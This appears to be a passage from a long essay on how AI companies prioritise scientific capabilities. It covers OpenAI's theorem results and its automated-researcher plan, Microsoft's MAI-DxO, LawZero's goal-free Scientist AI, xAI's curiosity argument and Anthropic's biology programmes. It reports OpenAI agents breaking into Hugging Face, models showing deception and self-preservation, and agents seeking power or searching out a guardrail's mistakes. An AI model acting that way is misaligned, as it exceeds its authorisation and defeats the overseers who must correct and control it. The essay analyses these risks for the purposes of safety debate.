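The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With K = 1 as an illustration and logarithms to base 2, 65,536 guests give a log n of 16, whose square root and logarithm are both 4. The fraction is then 1, and the algorithm does no better than trying every list. For about 10^77 guests the fraction is still one half. The refutation therefore changes what theorists believe about hard problems but will not speed up practical computation.

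Hundreds of papers had assumed ETH to show that other problems were hard. Fortnow points out that their conclusions may still be true, but ETH no longer supports them. The algorithm also gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Nor does it settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check also has answers that are easy to find.

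### Who has checked the results

OpenAI published a Lean proof of its ETH refutation, with a slightly weaker bound than the one in its paper. Fortnow had not verified the argument but thought it "safe to assume" that the hypothesis was dead. Anthropic released its own refutation shortly after OpenAI, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler versions. A 7 November headline still described the result as awaiting a verdict from experts (*Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, 2026). On 28 November Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who credit themselves with the main ideas and say that ChatGPT was invaluable in working them out. It is a good check on an argument when several experts simplify it, because each of them has to understand it. Even so, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really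 Find The Best Answer?* still called the result a claim in early December.

The Navier–Stokes proof also has a Lean version, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* stresses that anyone can run it. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean version gave mathematicians confidence in the result, pending further scrutiny. Lean's kernel cannot confirm that the formal statement matches Clay's wording, so people have to compare the two. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* reports that Clay also requires publication in an approved outlet and a waiting period before it accepts a solution. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

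The other two October results are harder to assess. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, which relays a report from The Verge, mentions a Lean proof only for ETH. In mid-November, when the mathematical physicist Peter Woit complained about the physics proofs in *Getting Access*, they were still secret and the group studying them had published no findings.

On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant, which says that some easily defined expressions cannot be calculated efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that both companies have Lean proofs and that three independently built checkers have accepted Anthropic's. It found no record of a full review by human mathematicians. A day later, OpenAI published nine more papers. One claims that, as n grows,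 the fastest possible method of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps.

Multiplying such tables is most of the computation in training a neural network. Root.cz does not assume that the new method will run well on real chips, but if it does, this piece of pure mathematics would make AI training cheaper. Even a programme confined to theorems could then speed up the development of capabilities that a cautious developer wanted to delay.

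### Objections to the way OpenAI publishes

Mathematicians began to organise before the largest results arrived. In June 2026 a group of 16 published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which had more than 130 signatories at its release, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the declaration's central point, that mathematicians can choose whether and how to adopt AI in their research and are responsible for keeping the discipline flourishing.

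Critics of the 6 October release objected that OpenAI had bypassed peer review, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* reports. Checking results takes much longer than producing them. If a model spends three hours on a result and a specialist needs three days to check it, checking a few hundred results would take one specialist several years.

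Mathematicians also get more from a problem than checking its solution. One of the ten August results was a theorem about games played with quantum particles, and Henry Yuen had proved a weaker form of it in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls working on the subject for a couple of years as a graduate student, learning a great deal of mathematics and finding out that he could solve hard problems. He would not trade that experience for anything, and a student who can look up the answer may never have it.

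OpenAI has taken advice from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI calls the group independent, but UA.News says OpenAI created it. AGMAI recommended that companies put results in scientific repositories, add Lean proofs, disclose how they selected problems, and pay for experts to analyse the results. It also advised them not to choose individuals for early access, because this makes access unequal, lets a company benefit from the reputations of those it chooses, and biases the selection.

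OpenAI followed part of this advice. It published Lean proofs and figures on how many problems the model attempted, which matter because a list of successes is misleading without the failures. It also gave $5 million to the Simons Foundation for workshops and conferences about AI results. But it used its own GitHub page instead of a scientific repository, and said it was still exploring alternatives. The shepherd groups go against the advice on early access, most clearly in physics, where only Gross's group has the proofs.

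Woit also reports, as hearsay, that a small group of American theorists was arranging preferred access to models and computing from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He writes that some physicists at a recent workshop would not discuss their ideas in front of people connected to these AI laboratories, for fear that somebody with better models would use those ideas first. If that fear spreads, scientists will share less, and an AI programme meant to speed up science could slow some of it down.

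### A general model or a mathematical specialist?

OpenAI called the model behind the May result general-purpose. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi attributes the August results to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI later sold as its flagship.

The model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is almost certainly general-purpose, although OpenAI has called it neither "general-purpose" nor "specialist". The company describes an "internal frontier model" that is significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra and did unprecedentedly well on its benchmarks, "including mathematics", which implies that OpenAI tested other abilities too. OpenAI published the result partly to show people what to expect from "upcoming models", and said in October that it was working towards releasing this one. Its October results in computer science and physics also came from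 internal models, though it may not have used the same one throughout. The Navier–Stokes model may still have had extra training in mathematics, as Gemini Deep Think did before its Olympiad.

This limits what prioritising mathematics could mean at OpenAI. The company can first demonstrate a new model publicly on mathematics, or spend more computing on theorems than on other uses. Either choice changes what people do with the model first, but the mathematical ability does not arrive before the ability to write code or run experiments, because all of them belong to the same model. The 6 October announcement gives a further reason for the choice, which is that testing internal models on mathematics and other sciences helps OpenAI develop tools for those fields.

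### An intern first, then a researcher

OpenAI's statement about research automation is much more specific. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that Altman said in October 2025 that an intern-level system would come by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. The Information reported at the time that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the same forecast. By spring 2026, building an automated researcher had become the company's "North Star" for the next few years, according to a summary of Heaven (2026), *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. Pachocki imagined "a whole research lab in a data center".

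OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declares the first stage, a research intern, complete. It defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The second stage is an automated researcher that works under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment, "enabling iterative improvements", and so would help to build its successors.

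OpenAI supported the claim with figures on its own staff's use of agents. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a workday. The median researcher, ranked by agent usage, spent more than $600 a day on agents at list prices. These figures measure how much work people hand to agents, not the quality of that work. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once, and planning accounted for very little of the agents' output. OpenAI called its measurements preliminary.

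OpenAI's plan explicitly orders two capabilities and gives a date for each. The intern comes before the automated researcher because it is easier to build and helps to build the researcher. By contrast, an advocate of differential technological development would want defences ready before the researcher existed, and would delay the researcher if they were not.

### Should automated AI research come early?

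OpenAI argues that automated research could help people solve alignment and build defences against increasingly capable AI, since an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". It says capable, aligned systems could also protect critical infrastructure, and that automation would make advanced intelligence cheaper and so spread its benefits. The safety argument could justify developing automated research first, because a tool that reduces a danger should come before the danger, but this tool also brings the danger closer.

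Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers at their present pace need six years to learn how to control a very powerful AI system and eight years to build one. The safety work then finishes two years before the system. If automation makes safety research twice as fast and capability research four times as fast, the safety work takes three years and the system two, so the safety work finishes a year late. If automation makes both four times as fast, the safety work takes a year and a half and the system two years, so the safety work still finishes first, but by six months instead of two years. OpenAI's argument therefore holds only if automated researchers speed up safety research at least nearly as much as they speed up capability research.

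The opposing view is that they probably won't, so automating AI research should come late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of caution about advanced AI, gave a version of this argument in November 2026, after Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous problem in number theory. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes him arguing that the methods behind such results should carry over to anything "you can definitely test", which includes making AI better at making AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had produced a large quantity of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon but could be made into one by the same process.

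His point about testing also applies to safety, which is harder to measure than capability. A researcher can see within days whether a new training method raises a model's scores, but nobody has a comparable test for whether the model would behave well once people could no longer correct it. MacAskill's concern that a small lead could become decisive is relevant here too.

There are two good replies. First, AI research may be harder to automate than mathematics because it depends on expensive experiments as well as reasoning. OpenAI itself expects computing power and the least automatable tasks to become the main bottlenecks. This would slow the process Yudkowsky fears, but also the safety research OpenAI promises. Second, waiting has a downside if people cannot solve alignment without AI's help. This supports using agents on alignment now, under close human direction, but does not by itself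 support building, by 2028, a system that improves every part of AI development.

OpenAI concedes much of the opposing case. It says its reasons for useful automation do not justify pursuing rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in quick succession. It also says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely and cannot assume that alignment will keep pace. It proposes to measure progress publicly, scale up safety work alongside capabilities, and slow down or stop if the risk becomes unacceptable. But it did not commit a fixed share of its agents' work to safety, and it kept the target date.

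### The four questions

OpenAI's plan orders capabilities by putting the automated intern before the automated researcher. But in the Navier–Stokes announcement and the October releases, OpenAI did not say that theorem proving should come before coding or AI research automation.

OpenAI has set dates for both stages of its plan for an automated researcher, but it does not argue that those dates are safer than later ones. In mathematics, it discusses timing mainly to inform people about the pace of progress.

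OpenAI claims that automated research would lower risk by helping with alignment, a benefit no company claimed for the mathematics and biology programmes described so far. The claim is about what the automated researcher could do once it exists, and OpenAI gave no reason to think the safety benefit would arrive before the added danger.

In the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, it further restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because of early signs that the model might have critical hacking ability. Over the next week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the workloads that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of that drop, so total computing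 in those workloads fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI itself concluded that when new rules exclude computing power from one use, it will go to another. The restriction delayed one model, but it did not require any of the freed computing to go to safety research or science.

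## Microsoft, LawZero and xAI: science linked to safety

OpenAI expects an automated researcher to help with safety once it exists. Microsoft, LawZero and xAI have each argued that a particular kind of AI, built for a scientific purpose, would itself be safer. Microsoft proposes limiting the subjects a very capable system works on. LawZero wants a system that explains the world but has no goals, and xAI wants one whose goal, understanding the universe, would lead it to value people. These arguments are about what a system should be like, and a developer could accept any of them without having a view on whether that system should come before some other capability.

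### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

On 6 November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now heads Microsoft's AI division, announced a superintelligence team and explained its purpose in an essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He thinks a superintelligence would probably keep improving itself, so people would have to contain it and align it with their interests repeatedly, and every laboratory, start-up and government would have to succeed. He wrote that nobody he had met could give a reassuring explanation of how to do this.

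His alternative, which he calls humanist superintelligence, is a series of separate systems for particular problems, with real restrictions on their autonomy. He expects these to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". He made the same case in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), an article for Project Syndicate. His examples of suitable uses are medicine, clean energy and an AI companion for everyone.

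The reasoning is plausible for a medical program that can do little besides interpret symptoms and test results, and whose advice doctors can compare with what happens to the patient. But this safety comes from the system's narrow abilities, so it matters whether Microsoft's medical system is narrow or is a general model that Microsoft uses for medicine.

### A panel of simulated doctors

Suleyman's main example was the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025.

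Most tests of medical AI present all the facts at once and ask a multiple-choice question. In this one, a doctor or a program starts with two or three sentences about a patient and then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a final diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals only what a doctor could have learned from that question or test. If the participant orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the model invents a result that fits the case, because in early trials the reply "Not Available" had given participants a hint that they were on the wrong track. Another language model scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counts as correct. Nori and colleagues estimated the cost of each diagnosis by adding $300 per visit to an American hospital system's price for every test.

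MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes an existing language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the last checks the panel's requests for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and got the wrong answer at a cost of $3,431. The panel immediately considered poisons found in the hospital, asked the patient about sanitiser and confirmed the answer with a test, for $795 in all.

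| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels with o3, combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors worked on the 56 most recent cases and the programs on all 304. This doesn't explain the gap, because the programs did no worse on the recent cases. o3 itself scored the diagnoses, but Microsoft's own doctors regraded 112 of them and disagreed with it on only five, usually because they thought it was too strict.

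Suleyman's essay makes the result look better than it was. He wrote that human doctors "max out at about 20%" and have to order many more expensive tests, but 20 per cent was the doctors' average, and the best reached 41 per cent. The version that scored 85 per cent spent more than twice as much per case as the doctors did. The cheaper version did beat the doctors on both accuracy and cost. However, the doctors were all generalists, and Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines because the answers are online. In practice, the doctors would have referred many of these patients to a specialist.

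None of the 304 patients was healthy, so the test could not measure false alarms. As an invented example, suppose 10 of 1,000 people who visit a clinic have a serious disease. A system that finds all ten but wrongly diagnoses 5 per cent of the others would give about 50 people a false diagnosis, five for every correct one. Nori and colleagues say the system still needs testing in everyday clinics.

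The most relevant result for Suleyman's argument is o3's score without the panel. OpenAI built o3 as a general-purpose model, which people also used for programming. With no spending limit, the panel raised its accuracy by only about three percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though it cut the cost of tests by 40 per cent. (Weaker models gained more, and the average improvement across models was 11 points.) Most of the diagnostic skill therefore came from the general model, and only Microsoft's instructions confined it to medicine. Microsoft could not have had this medical system until somebody had built a model about as capable as o3, with all its other abilities.

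### Beyond medicine

The companion is the most open-ended of Suleyman's three domains. He wants it to help people learn, act, be productive and feel supported, and to give every student a personal curriculum. These uses cover most of what a general assistant does.

Microsoft also had a commercial reason to announce the team when it did. Its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from doing its own AGI research and limited the size of the models it could train, according to Fortune (2025), and Suleyman called this a big limitation for a company of Microsoft's size. Microsoft announced the team after the two companies renegotiated the deal. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) took the launch as a sign that Microsoft wanted to catch up in the race to AGI. A company interested only in narrow medical programs would have had less need to escape a size limit, although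 MAI-DxO suggests that even a medical system may work best when built on a large general model.

In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), Suleyman called accelerating at all costs "a crazy suicide mission", and Microsoft promised to put human control ahead of maximum capability. But the plans he described after forming the team are not confined to bounded domains. Particle.news' *Mustafa Suleyman Sets 'Humanist Superintelligence' Red Lines*, a summary of a Bloomberg interview, reports that he expected autonomous assistants to become reliably useful within 6 to 18 months and agents to handle the following year's holiday shopping. An agent that shops for people visits many websites and spends their money, so it needs much of the autonomy that he had proposed to restrict. On Microsoft's website, Suleyman gives the team's mission as building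 "the safest, most capable systems that keep humans in control", which sets no limit on the systems' domain.

### A system without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, thinks the greater danger lies in AI systems that pursue goals. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that ChatGPT impressed and worried him when he tried it in early 2023. At the launch of LawZero in June 2025, he said that leading systems were already showing signs of deception and self-preservation.

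LawZero's plan comes from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, in which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness (preferring one outcome to another when everything else is equal). A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, whereas a program that estimates the chance of rain has no reason to prefer rain. Narrow systems are less risky because their intelligence lacks breadth, but Bengio and colleagues do not think they are risk-free.

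LawZero's proposed system, Scientist AI, would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and could only return a probability. The name refers to how scientists reason, and the system would not be restricted to scientific subjects. One of LawZero's design principles is that a system can understand the world to any depth and scope without having preferences about how events unfold. LawZero would therefore limit a system's agency, whereas Suleyman would limit the domain it works in.

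The 2025 design of Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes causal theories to explain the data. An inference machine then uses these theories to estimate how likely an answer is, given a question. The system never settles on one theory while others still fit the data, so its answers should show how uncertain it is.

Training such a system on ordinary text is risky because people lie, flatter and try to protect themselves, and a model that learns to imitate their writing may do the same. Companies then reward their models for answers that people like, which gives the models a further incentive to please. LawZero would instead label most text as a record that somebody said something, and label as fact only such things as measurements, proofs and the output of programs. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of people who write that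 the Earth is flat. The system should conclude that these people hold or express this belief, and look for the explanation that best fits everything else it has learned about the planet.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system gives a new drug a 20 per cent chance of working, and the manufacturer then announces that it works. Manufacturers say this about 95 per cent of drugs that work and 60 per cent of drugs that don't. By Bayes's rule, which gives the correct way to update a probability on new evidence,

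P(works | announcement) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.28.

The announcement makes little difference because the manufacturer would probably have made it whether or not the drug worked. A positive trial result occurs with 80 per cent of drugs that work and 5 per cent of those that don't, so the same rule would raise the probability that the drug works to about 86 per cent. A model that only imitated text about the drug might repeat the announcement.

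No computer can do this calculation exactly for every statement about the world, so a neural network would approximate it. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, because each question has only one correct probability for the network to approach. They contrast this with experiments in which current systems became more prone to deception when trained with more computing power.

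### The safety case of 2026

In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical argument for the design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Its most important requirement is that training must never reward the system for the effects of its answers. Suppose the system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A training method that rewarded forecasts for coming true would favour forecasts that cause what they predict. LawZero would train the system on a fixed set of past data, so the bank's failure could not affect that training. If the failure entered a later dataset, the system would have to explain it like any other event.

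Training is never perfect, so Bengio and colleagues also ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous system by accident. Their theorem, in simplified notation, is

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Randomly initialised, untrained systems are sorted into groups with about the same training error, and R is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous system would be at most one in a million.

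Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many errors that all point the same way. In their example, the system checks a chatbot's messages to initially healthy users, and severe harm to their mental health requires it to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of systems made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20,000. They say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Real errors may not be independent, since a single flaw in a network, such as underestimating the danger in politely worded messages, could cause thousands of them at once. They also concede that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Experiments that found many dangerous systems would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not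 prove it.

LawZero's public summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. The case covers hidden goals that the system might develop by itself, but not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents that use the system as a component. The whole method depends on the labelling of text, and Bengio and colleagues specify what this labelling must achieve but have no finished algorithm for it. In July 2026 LawZero had a detailed design and a conditional proof, but still needed to test the main assumptions by experiment.

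### From answering questions to acting

One objection is that anyone could turn a system that answers questions into an agent. A user could write a short program that asks Scientist AI which of a hundred actions is most likely to double the user's money by Friday. The program would carry out that action, report the result and ask again. Scientist AI would still have no goal, but the two together would pursue one and could act on the world.

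Bengio, Cohen and colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2025, along with the risk that someone would ask the system for help with a biological weapon or election propaganda. They proposed using Scientist AI as its own guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system would estimate the probability that the answer leads to harm, and withhold it if the risk were too high. The 2026 version compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it withholds the answer. If answering raised the chance of harm from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the odds would rise about tenfold, and a guardrail set to allow at most a fivefold increase would block the answer.

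A guardrail helps only if the person running the system leaves it on, and someone who stole the system could remove it. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures are not enough and also call for laws and treaties. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". LawZero hopes its board will help prevent such misuse.

Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours put the objection to Bengio in April 2026, and by then Bengio himself wanted to turn the predictor into an agent. He said his talks had focused too much on non-agentic systems, when the world is demanding and building agents. His plan is to use the honest predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and to build an agent from those estimates. He believes the agent can keep the predictor's safety guarantees.

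Bengio explained that a clever agent may find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, an agent that considers five harmful actions will probably get none of them approved, but an agent that searches through 100,000 will find about 100 that are. Bengio replies that the system can also estimate how far to trust its own probabilities and reject any question where they are unreliable. This would help, but the estimate comes from an imperfect network too, and an agent could search for mistakes in that as well. The July safety case does not cover agents, which LawZero says it is now researching. Bengio's reply is a reasonable plan, but whether the guarantees survive the conversion is still an open question. In his summary of the interview, Wiblin adds that critics doubt the method would be so solid in practice and fear it may come too late, because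 the leading models are improving quickly and cost so much to match.

### Curiosity as a safeguard

Elon Musk presented his company xAI in a talk on Twitter in July 2023. According to the transcript on Readwise, he wanted to build "a good AGI" whose overarching purpose was to understand the universe. He argued that this purpose made it safe. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that "the safest way to build an A.I." is to make one that is "maximally curious and truth-seeking".

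The argument is that an AI that wants to understand the universe will look for interesting things, and that humanity is more interesting than its absence, as a comparison of Earth with Mars and the other planets and moons shows. On this view, a superintelligent AI would want humanity to exist. Musk offered curiosity as an alternative to programming morality into the machine, and Dezeen, relaying Reuters, quotes him as calling it the best thing he could come up with for AI safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, which disputes the strategy, quotes him as saying that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but did not think that was realistic.

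The main objection is that a curious AI would not necessarily be kind. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a forum post, suggests that such an AI might be curious about the effects of different methods of torture. A biologist may find mice fascinating and breed thousands of them without doing the mice any good. The comparison with Mars also leaves out the more important alternative, whatever else a superintelligence could do with the Earth. It might make something it finds more interesting than people, or keep a few thousand people for study.

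The forum post adds that making an AI curious in exactly the right way is about as hard as giving it good values, so the plan doesn't avoid the problem it was meant to solve. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, who were not writing about xAI, argue that an AI agent with almost any goal, however innocent, has reason to preserve itself and gain power, because both help it achieve the goal. So an AI that wanted to understand the universe would have a use for more telescopes, computers and energy, and people would be competing with it for them. LawZero tries to build a system without preferences, whereas Musk relies on the system having the right one.

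The truth-seeking half of Musk's formula is more promising, since an AI that reports honestly is easier to supervise. But an AI could be honest and still have no interest in keeping people alive.

Musk returned to the argument in a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to *xAI's Mission*, a short unsigned summary, he connected understanding the universe with carrying humanity into the future. The summary also mentions protected zones for chimpanzees. If the comparison is between humans and those chimpanzees, it is not very reassuring, since chimpanzees in a reserve survive because people allow it, on land that people have chosen.

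Musk gave other reasons for starting xAI. *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’* (McBride and Metz, 2023) reports that he told an audience the company was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI. He also wanted to influence how AI turned out instead of just watching. He used science as a test of success too. According to CMSWire, he said that nobody should call a system AGI until it had solved at least one fundamental question.

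### Whether they claim an order

Suleyman wrote in his essay that "The order is key", but he was ranking human interests above the acceleration of technology. He did not say that medical AI should arrive before general assistants, and he presented a companion for everyone alongside it. His later promise to withhold superintelligence until control is proven is closer to a choice about what comes first, made for safety reasons, but it puts a method of control first rather than a scientific capability. Nobody can tell whether Microsoft will keep the promise until it has a system to withhold.

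Musk compared curiosity with programmed morality, not the timing of two capabilities. His argument does not depend on whether xAI finishes first or last. He thought AGI was inevitable and wanted to influence the outcome, which was a reason to build it quickly. He named nothing that xAI would hold back.

LawZero does make a claim about order, in that Bengio wants trustworthy AI to come before the untrustworthy kind and says that this lowers the risk of losing control. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), he said that the path to safe agents might start with a non-agentic system. The 2025 paper proposes using Scientist AI to design superintelligence, on the grounds that using agents for this would be particularly dangerous. In the 2026 interview, according to Wiblin, Bengio called it absurd to race to have today's untrustworthy models design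 their successors, which is close to what OpenAI plans. Bengio's aim resembles MacAskill's proposal to encourage capabilities that help people handle the dangers of other capabilities.

LawZero, a non-profit organisation devoted to the safer kind of system, has prepared for the possibility that agents become dangerous before its full design is ready. In the short term, it plans to adapt an existing leading model into a guardrail, which would offer weaker assurances but could be ready sooner. LawZero cannot make other companies wait, though, and Bengio told Fortune that the commercial pressure to automate work was "irresistible". That pressure helps to explain why he now offers the predictor as a check on other companies' agents and as a foundation for his own.

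LawZero wants to develop honest prediction first. It also hopes the predictor will speed up research in medicine and on climate change, but its argument about safety does not depend on these benefits.

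## Anthropic's case for AI in biology

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started out as a biologist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up the search for treatments. LawZero, by contrast, treats medicine as a side benefit. Amodei has argued at length for AI in biology and, more recently, for slowing AI down, but he seldom connects the two arguments.

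### The compressed century

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) lists biology and physical health first among five areas where AI could do the most good. He thinks progress in biology has the greatest potential to "directly and unambiguously improve the quality of human life". He imagines the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought could come as early as 2026.

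Amodei argues that extra intelligence helps less when other things are in short supply, just as hiring pilots doesn't help an air force that has run out of planes. In biology, cells grow at their own speed, animal experiments take months, and human studies can take years. Clean data are scarce, and living things are so complicated that it is hard to isolate the effect of changing one part. Even a country of geniuses would run into these limits, although Amodei expects it to find ways around some of them over time.

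Amodei makes the case for AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs people or robots to carry them out, and invents new methods of measurement. Many biologists conclude that AI can analyse their data but cannot produce more or better data, and he replies that they are thinking of the wrong kind of AI.

Amodei bases his estimate of how much AI could speed up biology on a small class of discoveries, mostly tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. He guesses that about one such discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come sooner, since biologists knew of CRISPR in the 1980s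 but took another 25 years to realise it could be used to edit genes. Several began as small, neglected projects, so money was apparently not the obstacle. At ten times the normal rate, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century".

Amodei doubts that a hundred years of progress could fit into one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. As an invented example, a treatment that needs six advances in sequence, each taking eight months of experiments, would take four years however many geniuses worked on it. But they could work on a thousand other sequences at the same time, and he expects most of the gain to come from this parallel work.

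The argument about missed opportunities is weaker than it looks. CRISPR seems overdue in hindsight, but biologists have noticed many other odd patterns in DNA that may lead nowhere, and nobody can tell how many would have led to something useful if studied earlier. Amodei does present the tenfold figure as a guess.

McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei's essay, sums up the essay's forecasts as the prevention and treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers. These advances would follow the arrival of general intelligence, as in DeepMind's founding slogan. The essay treats AlphaFold, "a narrow tool in a narrow domain", as a proof of principle. When Amodei writes that the key question is how fast everything happens "and in what order", he means the order in which intelligence overcomes the obstacles in each field, not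 which AI capabilities should come first.

### Grants, products and a laboratory

Anthropic supports researchers through its AI for Science grant programme. One of the projects it describes is Biomni, a Stanford platform that gives an AI agent access to hundreds of databases and programs. Anthropic says researchers spend a lot of time choosing and mastering such tools when they could be running experiments.

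The first large commercial product was Claude for Life Sciences, launched in October 2025 and described that day in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025). It connects Claude to software that laboratories already use, such as electronic notebooks, and consulting firms help customers to install it. Anthropic reported that Claude scored 0.83 on a test of understanding laboratory protocols, against 0.79 for people. The drug maker Novo Nordisk had used Claude to cut the preparation of clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes, a large saving, though in paperwork. Anthropic was also seeking business customers in general, and their number had grown from under 1,000 to more than 300,000.

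In February 2026 Anthropic announced partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Jonah Cool, who helps lead its life-science work, told Fortune (2026) that AlphaFold was incredible but that Anthropic was doing something different, "embedding AI into their daily work". Three months later Google took much the same position, saying that general agents would bring the next discoveries. Anthropic also joined a project by Basecamp Research and Nvidia to build a very large genomic database, which R&D World says will make Claude a more useful research partner.

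Claude Science, a tool for researchers, followed in June. Anthropic also announced its own drug discovery programme, aimed at neglected diseases that ordinary drug companies would not pursue. Such medicines would be welcome, but according to R&D World, Anthropic presented the programme as a way to gain experience and credibility with the drug companies to which it sells Claude Science. Avoiding profitable diseases also keeps Anthropic from competing with those customers. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, did not say what would happen to a promising drug candidate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Launches In-House Biology Lab To Accelerate AI-Led Drug Discovery* reports that he later said the company was not running clinical trials.

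Anthropic has also bought expertise, acquiring the biotechnology start-up Coefficient Bio for $400 million in shares, according to The News International's *Anthropic sets up biology lab to expand AI drug research* (2026).

In one experiment, Claude designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target as many drugs do. Two outside laboratories tested the designs and found at least one binder for 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* gives an overall hit rate (the share of designs that worked) of over 20 per cent, ranging by target from zero to 90 per cent. Two of the targets were new, but most were standard ones that researchers had studied extensively, so Claude may have had a good deal of published work to draw on.

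In the spring of 2026 Anthropic formed a research group with its own laboratory near San Francisco. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) says the group's aim was to find out whether general AI models could speed up discoveries like CRISPR, and links that aim to the biology chapter of Amodei's essay.

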